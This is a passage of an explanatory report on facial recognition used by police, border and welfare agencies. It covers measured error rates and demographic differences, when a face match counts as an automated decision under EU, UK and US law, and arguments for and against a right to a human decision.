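# Human Review and Democratic Control of Automated Identification by Public Bodies

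## How automated identification works and where it errs

Automated identification uses software to establish who a person is by comparing data about them, such as a face image, with stored records. Police officers use the result to stop and arrest people, border officials use it to admit them, and other agencies use it to decide whether to pay them. Fingerprints and irises can also be used, but most of the present dispute concerns faces, which a camera can capture from across a street without the person's cooperation. An unusual amount of the evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where police scan millions of faces without a statute written for the purpose. The country's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, has tested the software and published the error rates.

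### Verifying, identifying and classifying

One-to-one verification checks a claimed identity. At an airport passport gate, for example, software compares the traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. One-to-many identification starts without a claim. The software compares a face with every record in a set, which may hold a few hundred people or many millions, and reports the records that resemble it. Each extra record adds another chance that two strangers will look alike, so at the same setting a search over a large set produces more false matches than a single comparison. Verification errors mostly affect people who came forward to prove their identity, but a false identification can affect a passer-by who never knew of the comparison.

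The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes this distinction. *Recital 17* in its preamble excludes verification from "remote biometric identification" on the ground that confirming a claimed identity is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights. That is easier to accept for unlocking a phone than for access to a public service, which the recital also mentions, because a failed check there can delay a payment.

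Software can also estimate a person's age, sex or mood from a face. This is called classification, and it needs no stored record of the person because the output is a category, not a name. A camera that estimates whether a customer is over 18 is classifying them, but comparing their face with photographs of wanted people is identification. A wrong age estimate misdescribes the customer, while a false match links them to someone else's warrant or criminal record.

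### From a picture to an alert

Facial recognition software works in a fixed order, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software finds a face in the image, converts its features into a numerical template, and compares that template with the stored ones. Each comparison yields a similarity score. The score is not a probability, so 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the two pictures show the same person. Scores from different products cannot be compared directly because each supplier has its own scale.

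The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match, meaning that it classes two records as showing the same person, when their score reaches it. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted people, that a lower one does the reverse, and that the police have to choose the balance.

No threshold removes the problem of people who look alike. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's tests included a pair of identical twins. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) records that the software never mistook one for the other, but the similarity scores between them fell within the range normal for two pictures of one person. If only one twin had been in the database, a search for the other could well have produced a match. Something similar happened in London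 in February 2024, when the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist image of his brother, according to *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* in the trade publication Biometric Update.

### Live, retrospective and officer-initiated searches

UK police use the same basic process in three ways. In live facial recognition, cameras on a van or a lamppost film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist, which holds stored records of people the police are looking for. If a score meets or exceeds the threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who compare the two images and decide whether to approach the person. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, mostly from custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*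 (2026).

Retrospective facial recognition starts from an existing picture, such as one from CCTV or a doorbell camera. The software returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar records, and a trained operator reviews it before passing any match to an investigator. Police forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, against some 19 million custody images. The Home Office *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of that system describes the results as intelligence, not evidence. Unlike an alert, a candidate list does not require a threshold. If the operator applies none, the software always returns its best candidates, so a search for someone who is not in the database returns only the wrong people.

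In the third use, which is officer-initiated, an officer stops someone who can't or won't give a name, photographs them with a phone and searches the image on the spot. South Wales and Gwent police use this, and POST reports a trial in London. The AI Act classifies systems by timing, as "real-time" or "post", and a recital adds that deployers may not avoid the real-time rules by introducing a minor delay.

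In all three, a person checks the match before anyone acts on it. On that basis, the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) states that the technology "is not automated decision making". How much protection this gives depends on how well people check matches and how many of the matches they receive are wrong.

### How many alerts are right

A false-alert rate that sounds negligible can still leave most alerts wrong. Take an illustrative case. A camera scans 100,000 faces, and ten of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those ten, and one in every 6,000 other faces triggers an alert by mistake. The result is nine true alerts and about 17 false ones, so only 35% of the alerts are right. In general, with *N* faces, *S* sought people among them, a detection rate *d* and a false-alert rate *f*:

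share of alerts that are right = *S·d* / (*S·d* + (*N* − *S*)·*f*)

| Sought people among 100,000 faces | False-alert rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 6,000 | 9 | about 17 | 35% |
| 10 | 1 in 60,000 | 9 | about 1.7 | 84% |
| 1 | 1 in 60,000 | 0.9 | about 1.7 | 35% |

The last two rows describe the same software at the same setting, used on different crowds. When sought people are rare enough, even a very small error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than correct ones. An officer who knows only that the system "is wrong once in 60,000 faces" therefore cannot tell whether an alert is probably right.

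Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reported false-alert rates for the NEC software that the Metropolitan and South Wales police forces use, at a threshold of 0.6. The rate was one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from the length of the list. Detection was 89% in both cases.

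### What police forces report

In the Metropolitan Police's street deployments, far more than 35% of alerts are correct. POST reports 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and Reuters puts the number of faces scanned at more than 3 million, which means fewer than one false alert per 300,000 faces. One likely reason is that the force has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Mansfield observed no false alerts at that threshold. The other likely reason is that more of the people passing the cameras were being sought. The London figures work out at nearly 70 true alerts per 100,000 faces, compared with nine in the illustration. At that rate, about four in five alerts would have been correct even with one false alert per 6,000 faces.

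That density varies from place to place. London's 962 arrests were about one for every 3,100 faces. Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary, by Biometric Update's figures, scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments and recorded 26 arrests, one in about 15,600. For Essex, Statewatch's *England* (2026) cites a count of 2.2 million faces and 117 arrests, one in almost 19,000. Arrests only roughly indicate how many sought people are in a crowd, since they also depend on who is on the list and what officers choose to do. Still, with the same software at the same setting, a smaller share of alerts would probably be correct in Hampshire than in London, and London's record is a poor guide to the results of a national rollout.

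Arrest figures also need careful reading because they can include arrests that did not result from an alert. Suffolk Constabulary reported four arrests from three operations in August 2026, but two of them came on a deployment in which the system generated no alerts.

The count of false alerts leaves out the people the system missed, because nobody knows how many people on the list walked by. If the system detected 89% of them in the street, as it did in the laboratory, the 2,067 true alerts would mean it missed someone on the list about 250 times. The count also depends on the force's own judgement of which alerts were wrong. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged. For the other six, the count does not show how long the stop lasted or what it involved. Officers held Thompson for 30 minutes and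 threatened him with arrest, though he showed them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner.

A "true" alert does not mean that the police had grounds to detain the person. Reuters watched officers in Victoria question a flagged man and let him go. The alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant. An alert can also match the right face to an out-of-date watchlist entry, and a count of false alerts would not include that error.

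Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. This alone does not show that the software treats Black people worse, because the force's figure does not include how many Black people were scanned. It is still suggestive. If half of all passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk of a false match, eight or more of the ten would be Black in about one such year in 18. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also raise the number, since false matches tend to occur between people of the same group. A controlled test is needed to separate these causes.

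There are few outside checks on police forces' figures. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, has said that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework". The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, but Statewatch found that the force had not released the full evaluation.

### What the laboratory tests found

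Because the people in a crowd are unknown, the National Physical Laboratory tests systems by adding volunteers it can identify. In July and August 2022, 401 volunteers, most of them film extras and some of them teenage police cadets, walked past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, generally ten times each. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it against a watchlist of the volunteers' own photographs to measure detection, and against roughly 180,000 custody images of other people to measure false alerts. The custody images came in equal numbers from men and women and from Asian, Black and White people, by their own description. The laboratory has reused the material for each product since, so the results can be compared across products, although the scores each product gives cannot.

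Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in the NEC software's detection rates between ethnic groups or between men and women at a threshold of 0.6. The system detected 83% of those under 20 and 93% of those aged 42 and over, partly because shorter people were hidden behind others in a crowd. False alerts were more common at lower thresholds. They affected one volunteer at 0.62 and seven at 0.60, too few to establish a demographic pattern. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black volunteers than White or Asian volunteers received them. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible.

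The newest published test concerns Corsight, which supplies Essex Police. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 89% detection at a threshold of 55, the one Essex uses, and an expected false-alert rate of one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. The laboratory based that rate on seven false alerts from a test with a larger watchlist, and scaled it down. The seven alerts involved three people, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man, and the group averages imply that the woman received five of them, on half of her ten walks. A person who happens to resemble someone on the list is likely to trigger a false alert again the next time they pass.

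Seven false alerts are too few to show whether the software errs more often on Black people, as the laboratory acknowledges. Yet its criteria count a system as "equitable" when differences between groups are not statistically significant, a condition that is easy to meet in a small test. Lower thresholds produce more errors to analyse. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences became significant. White volunteers triggered none, while Black women triggered them on 2.67% of passes against the full test watchlist. Scaled to a watchlist of 18,000 images, the rate for Black women is about one in 375, far above the College of Policing's guideline of fewer than one in 1,000. The average for everyone is one in 1,900, which meets the guideline. With a watchlist of 1,800, the laboratory rates the same threshold as equitable.

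In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police explains why it has kept its threshold at 55. Lowering it to 51 would have raised detection by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23, which the police's chief scientific adviser thought was not necessarily worthwhile. He also advised against going above 55 because more offenders would be missed. The force had paused its deployments after a University of Cambridge study found that the software detected Black men at a significantly higher rate than other groups. The laboratory also measured a higher detection rate for Black men (94%) than for White men (86%), but did not find the difference significant. Essex Police also states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is accurate for the laboratory's test at 55, but that test produced only seven alerts, so it was very unlikely to find such evidence.

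The clearest group differences appear in results from the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database. In the laboratory's 2025 test, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches when that person was in the database and no threshold applied. The problem arises when the person is not in the database. The table shows how often such searches returned at least one wrong candidate, by the group of the person in the submitted picture.

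| Threshold | Correct person found | Wrong candidate returned: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

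Lowering the setting from 0.85 to 0.80 finds 1.6 percentage points more of the people sought, but about thirteen times as many searches return a wrong candidate. The Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and says the software finds a correct match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's figures, detection reaches 99% only at settings of 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

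These errors affect people whose custody photographs are in the database, not the stranger in the CCTV picture. They may appear on a candidate list for a crime they had nothing to do with. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the mix of pictures that police submit also matters. With equal numbers from each group, Black women made up 37% of top-ranked wrong candidates at 0.70. When the laboratory reweighted the pictures to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9% and White men became the largest group, at 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of pictures can affect the balance more than the algorithm does. This is true of the totals, but an individual Black woman in the database is still just as likely to be wrongly listed when police search for another Black woman.

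The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors of either kind, for any group, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale. Outside this range, differences between groups returned. At a much stricter threshold, for example, the software found 97.4% of Asian volunteers and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

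This is a large improvement on the older product, but both tests were easier than police work. The volunteers' pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, with the whole face visible, and the laboratory warns that poorer images can shift the scores and may require a different threshold. The test database was also about a hundred times smaller than the real one. While false matches are rare, they rise roughly in proportion to the number of records. A Cognitec search at 0.85 returned a wrong candidate 0.2% of the time in the test, so it might do so in about a fifth of searches against 19 million images. The range of scores that produced no errors with 180,000 good photographs may be narrower, or disappear, when police search the national database with pictures from a doorbell camera.

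## When a match becomes a decision about a person

A match has no effect on anyone until an official or a machine acts on it. European and British law give people special protection when a machine acts alone. The Home Office says that police facial recognition "is not automated decision making". If this is correct, people whom the cameras flag cannot rely on that protection.

### Three conditions

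Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency in the case, sets three conditions for the right to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

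The GDPR does not define a decision, and the Court reads the word broadly enough to include a calculation or a practical measure. A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or status, such as an arrest or the withdrawal of a benefit. A similarly significant effect does not change the person's rights but matters about as much. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically.

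The right does not apply if any one condition fails. Software that compares a passer-by with a watchlist, finds nothing and deletes the template has worked without human help, but nothing has happened to the passer-by. When a phone fails to recognise its owner, the decision is automated but not very important. An arrest after a month of detective work is serious, but people decided to make it. Cases are difficult when software does nearly all the work and a person takes the last step.

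Read literally, "solely" would let a public body avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office, says that human review must be more than token. It adds that review is a legal duty in its own right and also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. By adding a reviewer, a public body therefore takes the decision outside Article 22, and the person loses that article's right to contest it. Other laws may still require transparency or review, as LOTI notes, but a person can end up with fewer rights after a poor review than with no review at all.

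### What the laws prohibit

Article 22 is a prohibition, and the Court held that it applies whether or not the person invokes it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In these cases, the "right to a human decision" is a right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision.

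The GDPR gives facial data extra protection because it counts biometric data as a special category when a body uses it to identify someone. An automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police work against crime. Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only a law, not consent or a contract, can authorise such a decision, and that law must at least guarantee the right to human intervention. According to a European Parliament summary, the Directive also allows police to process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary.

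The UK no longer follows this model. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force on this point since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". With ordinary data, a public body may now automate a significant decision if it tells the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. For faces, a ban with exceptions remains, but the police exception is wide, since a force may take a solely automated decision on biometric data if the law requires or authorises it. Bodies outside law enforcement that rely on legal authority must also show a substantial public interest.

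The Act does not define "meaningful", but it names one factor to consider: how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's behaviour, health or finances. Working out whose face is in a picture is not obviously profiling, so this factor offers little help with identification. With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations listing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could in principle use these to settle whether an officer's glance at an alert counts.

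Under the Act, the police need not inform a person or hear their objections if doing so would prejudice an investigation, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect then gets a review without asking for it or knowing about it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as "entirely" automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore fall outside that definition if an official could reject every match but never did, though the official's role might well not count as meaningful human involvement under the police rules.

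Article 5(3) of the EU's AI Act forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of a real-time remote biometric identification system. Article 26(10) applies the same rule to law enforcement authorities that search recorded images. Both articles also deal with who must authorise the search. Unlike the data protection rules, this prohibition has no exception for decisions that national law authorises, but it is narrower because it covers only legal effects. Half an hour of unpleasant questioning that a person was free to leave would probably fall outside it.

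| Rule | Effect that triggers it | Human role that takes a decision outside it | Can national law authorise a fully automated decision on a face match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Legal or similarly significant | Not defined | Yes, for substantial public interest and with safeguards |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Adverse legal, or significant | Not defined | Yes, with safeguards |
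| UK Act, police | Adverse legal, or similarly significant and adverse | Meaningful involvement | Yes, with safeguards that may give way to an investigation |
| UK Act, intelligence services | Significant | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) | Adverse legal | Not defined | No |

### When a score is the decision

Under all of these rules, much depends on which step counts as the decision. The leading case is SCHUFA. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a negative report on her creditworthiness. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase the errors. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions.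 The data protection commissioner in Hesse refused to intervene, and OQ went to court.

The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision, not merely preparation for the lender's decision, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

Its main reason was a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank would not know how it was calculated. Treating the score as a decision gives the duty to explain it to SCHUFA, which knows how it was calculated.

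The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how others use it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* observes that the effect depends mainly on how much weight lenders give the score, and that the German court still had to establish whether it had played a determining role in OQ's case. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave, rather than examining for itself what a loan officer does with a low score.

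### Does this apply to a face match?

There is a good case that a match can itself be a decision about a person. A similarity score, like a credit score, comes from an automated calculation that the person acting on it usually cannot explain. One agency may also run the software while another makes the arrests. If officers acted on nearly every match, it would be hard to say why a constable's approval makes the decision a human one when a bank's final signature does not.

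The SCHUFA case also differs from a police match. The judgment interpreted the GDPR, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to the Directive that governs the police. According to the GDPR's preamble, Article 22 mainly protects people against the evaluation of "personal aspects" such as reliability or behaviour. A match does not evaluate these, though the article's wording covers automated processing in general. A police force that runs its own system can be asked to explain it, so the gap in protection that concerned the Court is smaller. UK courts may consider the judgment but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit.

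The most important difference between a match and a credit score is that an officer can check the match. The officer can compare the two pictures and, in the street, question the person and ask to see a document. A bank clerk has no second source for the probability that a stranger will repay a loan.

This also affects how a court should measure reliance. The finding that banks refused "in almost all cases" is evidence of deference because nobody knows which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. With face matches, the same statistic could mislead. By the Metropolitan Police's count, all but ten of its alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so an officer who checked every alert perfectly would have agreed with the software almost as often as one who never checked. The wrong matches are more informative. Officers left four of those ten people alone, which is some evidence that they do not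 simply follow alerts, although ten cases are very few and an officer may let someone pass for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

The reasoning in SCHUFA should therefore apply where officials cannot practically check a match, or can but do not. It applies poorly where they regularly reject wrong matches based on their own observation. A rule that treated every match as a decision would ignore this difference, as does the Home Office's blanket statement that no match is a decision.

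### An alert in the street

When a live camera produces a match, the officer decides whether to approach. At that point the officer usually knows only about the match, since the passer-by has done nothing to attract attention. Yet the approach alone is unlikely to meet the law's third condition, because a question that someone may decline to answer does not change their rights.

The law has to treat detention as a separate decision. By then, the officer may have spoken to the person and seen identification, but the detention is still based solely on the match if nothing else supports it. When Shaun Thompson was stopped, the documents he produced pointed away from the match, and evidence that an officer sees and disregards does not support a detention.

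Under the UK Act, the rules on automated decisions probably do not cover an ordinary alert, because an officer compares the pictures before anyone acts. They would cover a detention only if that comparison and whatever followed fell short of meaningful human involvement, which depends on what the reviewer was able to do. The AI Act's rule would fit such a detention better if it happened in the EU, because the rule concerns the basis of the decision and does not mention human involvement.

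### A candidate list and a line-up

Retrospective searches put more people between the software's output and an arrest. An operator picks a candidate from the list the software returns, an investigator puts that person's photograph in a line-up, a witness chooses it, and an officer makes the arrest. Humans make every decision after the search, but the person would not have been in the line-up if the software had not listed them.

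None of the tests clearly covers this case. Appearing in a line-up has no legal effect, and by the time of the arrest a witness has identified the suspect. But that identification adds less than it seems to, because it is not independent of the software's match. The software selected the candidate for looking like the person in the picture, so even an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the offender, and the witness may choose them for the same resemblance. A court could use SCHUFA to treat the listing itself as the decision if investigators nearly always pursued the top candidate, but that would require records of what they did with the other candidates.

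American courts can also address the problem by asking whether police had sufficient grounds for an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a November ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky. Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He accuses the detective of relying solely on facial recognition, against a department policy that treats matches only as leads. The judge refused to dismiss the suit, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

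A human plainly decided to arrest Osorio. That might have been a defence under the European data protection rules, but it did not help the detective, because the judge considered what supported the arrest, not who decided on it. This seems to me the more useful test for policing, though it offers nothing to someone whose name went into a line-up but who was never arrested.

### A border gate and a fraud finding

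When an automated passport gate stays shut, no person has made that decision. This is usually not a refusal of entry, because an officer then checks the passport and decides whether to admit the traveller. The failed match delays the traveller and may raise some suspicion. A few minutes' delay is hardly a significant effect, though a missed flight might be. If the gate's result were final, the refusal would meet all three of the GDPR's conditions. The AI Act's rule would not apply to a gate that only compares a face with a passport, because the Act excludes verification.

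Biometric Update found that the US inventory of government AI lists systems at Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that can both compare a traveller with one record (one-to-one verification) and search many records for a match (one-to-many identification), and that immigration agents elsewhere use the same systems. An officer who receives a traveller from a gate that uses one of these systems may see another person's record on the screen, which is harder to dismiss than a failed comparison.

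Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud by looking for discrepancies in claimants' records. The system classified people whose identity was already known, rather than identifying them by their faces. For about two years, it issued findings of fraud without an employee's involvement. Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said that the system sent them questionnaires they never saw and treated their silence as grounds for a finding. The agency later reviewed some 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93% did not involve fraud.

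Here the software made the decisions, and the consequences included repayment demands and heavy penalties. The case clearly meets all three conditions, but that would not have made the system unlawful in Europe. Under the GDPR's preamble, a law may authorise automated decisions for fraud monitoring. Because employment records are not biometric data, the UK Act would allow such decisions without special authorisation, as long as the agency informed claimants and offered human intervention. Those safeguards would do little to help a claimant who never saw the notice.

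### Mobile Fortify

Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) dates its use from May 2025. An agent photographs a face, fingerprints or a document, US Customs and Border Protection's systems compare the data with government records, and the app displays "possible matches" with biographical information. The agent then decides whether to detain the person. The match gives the agent a name, and the record under that name gives an immigration status, which may be wrong or out of date even when the match is correct.

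Officials have given conflicting accounts of how much the result counts. In a statement carried by Common Dreams, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of status and had told his committee that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app indicates that the person is an alien. Publicly, the department says that agents must confirm results by other means and that the results are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*.

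The department's own paperwork does not fit easily with that second account. It classifies the app as "high-impact", which the White House budget office defines, in words quoted by Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with significant effects. Just Security argues that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, which makes this a wider test than "solely". An agency might also apply the label out of caution, so the label does not prove that agents defer to the app, but it does show that the department considers the results important enough to need special safeguards. Yet the inventory lists the testing, impact assessment, operator training and appeal process as still in progress, although the app is already in use.

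Thompson's account is second-hand, and it describes permission to ignore a birth certificate, not an order to do so. But EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) states that its signatories know of no other US law enforcement agency whose policy treats a face match as definitive. The software is not accurate enough to justify that policy. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names for one detained woman in Oregon, both wrong.

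If agents follow the policy that Thompson describes, the European and UK police tests should cover the detentions they make, because an agent who is allowed to disregard all contrary evidence adds little to the match. If agents follow the department's public account, the tests probably would not. The looser UK test for the intelligence services would exclude the app in either case, since an agent can always reject a result. None of these laws applies to ICE. The high-impact label requires risk management but does not give the person being scanned a right to a human decision.

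A version for local police divides the work differently. According to a 2025 ICE privacy document described in Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, the officer receives either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. The software comes closest to deciding alone when it clears someone, and rules written for adverse effects would not cover that decision. The code leaves the harder decision to people, but the officer also learns from it that the software has not cleared the person, before anyone has explained why.

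CBP offered local forces an app called Mobile Identify until December 2025, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' summary of the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. The bill would confine both apps to ports of entry. Plans for local use continued, and in June Anderson (2026) reported in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* on a department document outlining how local police would receive the technology used by federal immigration agents.

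## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

European and UK law protect people against decisions in which no human took a real part, but they leave open what a person gains when a human decides. If the only gain is fewer mistakes, the protection should end once machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It should remain, however accurate machines become, if an official owes people something that no machine can give.

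The legal scholar Huq makes the fullest case against a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). People design the software, choose its data and adjust it, he argues, so hardly any system works without human involvement. The right must therefore mean that a human considers the case after the machine has classified the person. Huq examines four grounds for such a right and finds that none justifies a general one: the accuracy of decisions across the population, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to act on reasons and treat people as individuals, and the wider effects of machine decisions on society.

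Most of his examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An identification is a claim about a present or past fact, so several of his objections are stronger or weaker when applied to it.

### Accuracy

The simplest argument for a human decision is about mistakes:

1. People have a right to a procedure that keeps serious errors at an acceptable level.
2. A procedure in which a human decides, or reviews the machine's result, produces fewer such errors than a machine alone.
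3. People therefore have a right to a human decision.

Huq denies that human involvement generally reduces errors. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine forecasts could have cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. Researchers also found that probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk scores. Huq's other main example is American sentencing, where differences between judges almost doubled in some places after the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. This evidence is weaker, because there is no known correct sentence to compare against, and Huq accepts that a disparity alone does not prove a fault.

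All of this evidence dates from before 2020, and none of it concerns faces. A probation officer who overrides a score is still guessing about the future. An official who checks an identity can look for evidence that the software never had, such as a passport or a fingerprint. Whether the check reduces errors then depends on how many matches were wrong to begin with. If *p* is the share of matches that are right, *c* the share of wrong matches that the reviewer rejects, and *m* the share of right matches that the reviewer rejects by mistake, review lowers the total number of errors when

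(1 − *p*)·*c* > *p*·*m*

Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of false alerts and 2% of correct ones. These rates are invented, and only experiments can provide real ones. In the earlier illustration, with 17 false alerts and nine correct ones, this reviewer would prevent almost 14 mistaken stops and rarely reject a correct alert. With the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, the same reviewer would prevent eight mistaken stops but reject about 41 correct alerts.

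Huq's objection could therefore hold in London if errors are simply counted. But a simple count gives stopping an innocent person the same weight as missing a sought one. In this example, review is worthwhile if a mistaken stop is more than about five times as bad as a missed alert. Criminal law already weighs errors unequally by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go free. How much worse a mistaken stop is depends on what officers do during it and whom they are looking for, so the accuracy argument may justify review for one watchlist but not another.

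### Taking part

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom a housing agency refused assistance after an automated background check. The mistake came to light only because one employee looked into the result. Cases like hers suggest a different argument:

1. People have a right to put their side before a public body acts against them.
2. Only a human can take account of what they say.
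3. People therefore have a right to a human decision.

Huq distinguishes taking part in a decision for its own sake from taking part because it might change the result, and he thinks the law gives little weight to the first interest. American defendants may choose their own lawyer even if the choice does not help them, but he sees this as a right to pick a representative, not a right to take part personally. He also doubts that a human hearing is more respectful. A hurried official may humiliate or dislike a claimant, while a machine's impersonal treatment may avoid both harms. Some people may want a human because they hope for mercy, but nobody can claim mercy as a right.

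Taylor's interest was in the result, and Huq accepts that people like her have information that a system lacks. But he objects that people whom the system had correctly refused would also appeal, and that reviewers could not reliably tell them from people like Taylor. Who appealed might depend on wealth and education. Where only a fixed list of facts is legally relevant, an appellant would have nothing new to add. If the software ignores something important, the agency should correct it for everyone, and reviewing cases one at a time might delay that correction. Huq's main question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed, rather than whether it was wrong about her.

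This objection is much weaker for identification, as Taylor's case shows. O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) reports that the check confused her with another woman who had a criminal record. A claim of mistaken identity is unusually easy to test, because a dishonest claimant cannot easily produce another person's fingerprints, whereas they could exaggerate hardship. Whether someone is the person sought is a narrow question, but many facts may bear on it, including some that no face comparison takes in, such as the brother whom Shaun Thompson resembled. Correcting the software later also does not help someone the police are already holding.

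It is doubtful that only a human can take account of what the person says. A machine can check a claim of mistaken identity by reading the chip in a passport or comparing fingerprints. The argument therefore supports a prompt chance to contest the match with a person or machine that can correct it. On a street, that usually means the officer making the stop.

### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends human judgment as the way to achieve individual justice, which means assessing a case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. The argument runs as follows:

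1. Justice sometimes requires a public body to assess a case on its own merits.
2. Software that learns from data can only generalise from other cases.
3. A human can notice what is unusual about a case and respond to it.
4. Where justice requires individual assessment, a human must therefore make the decision.

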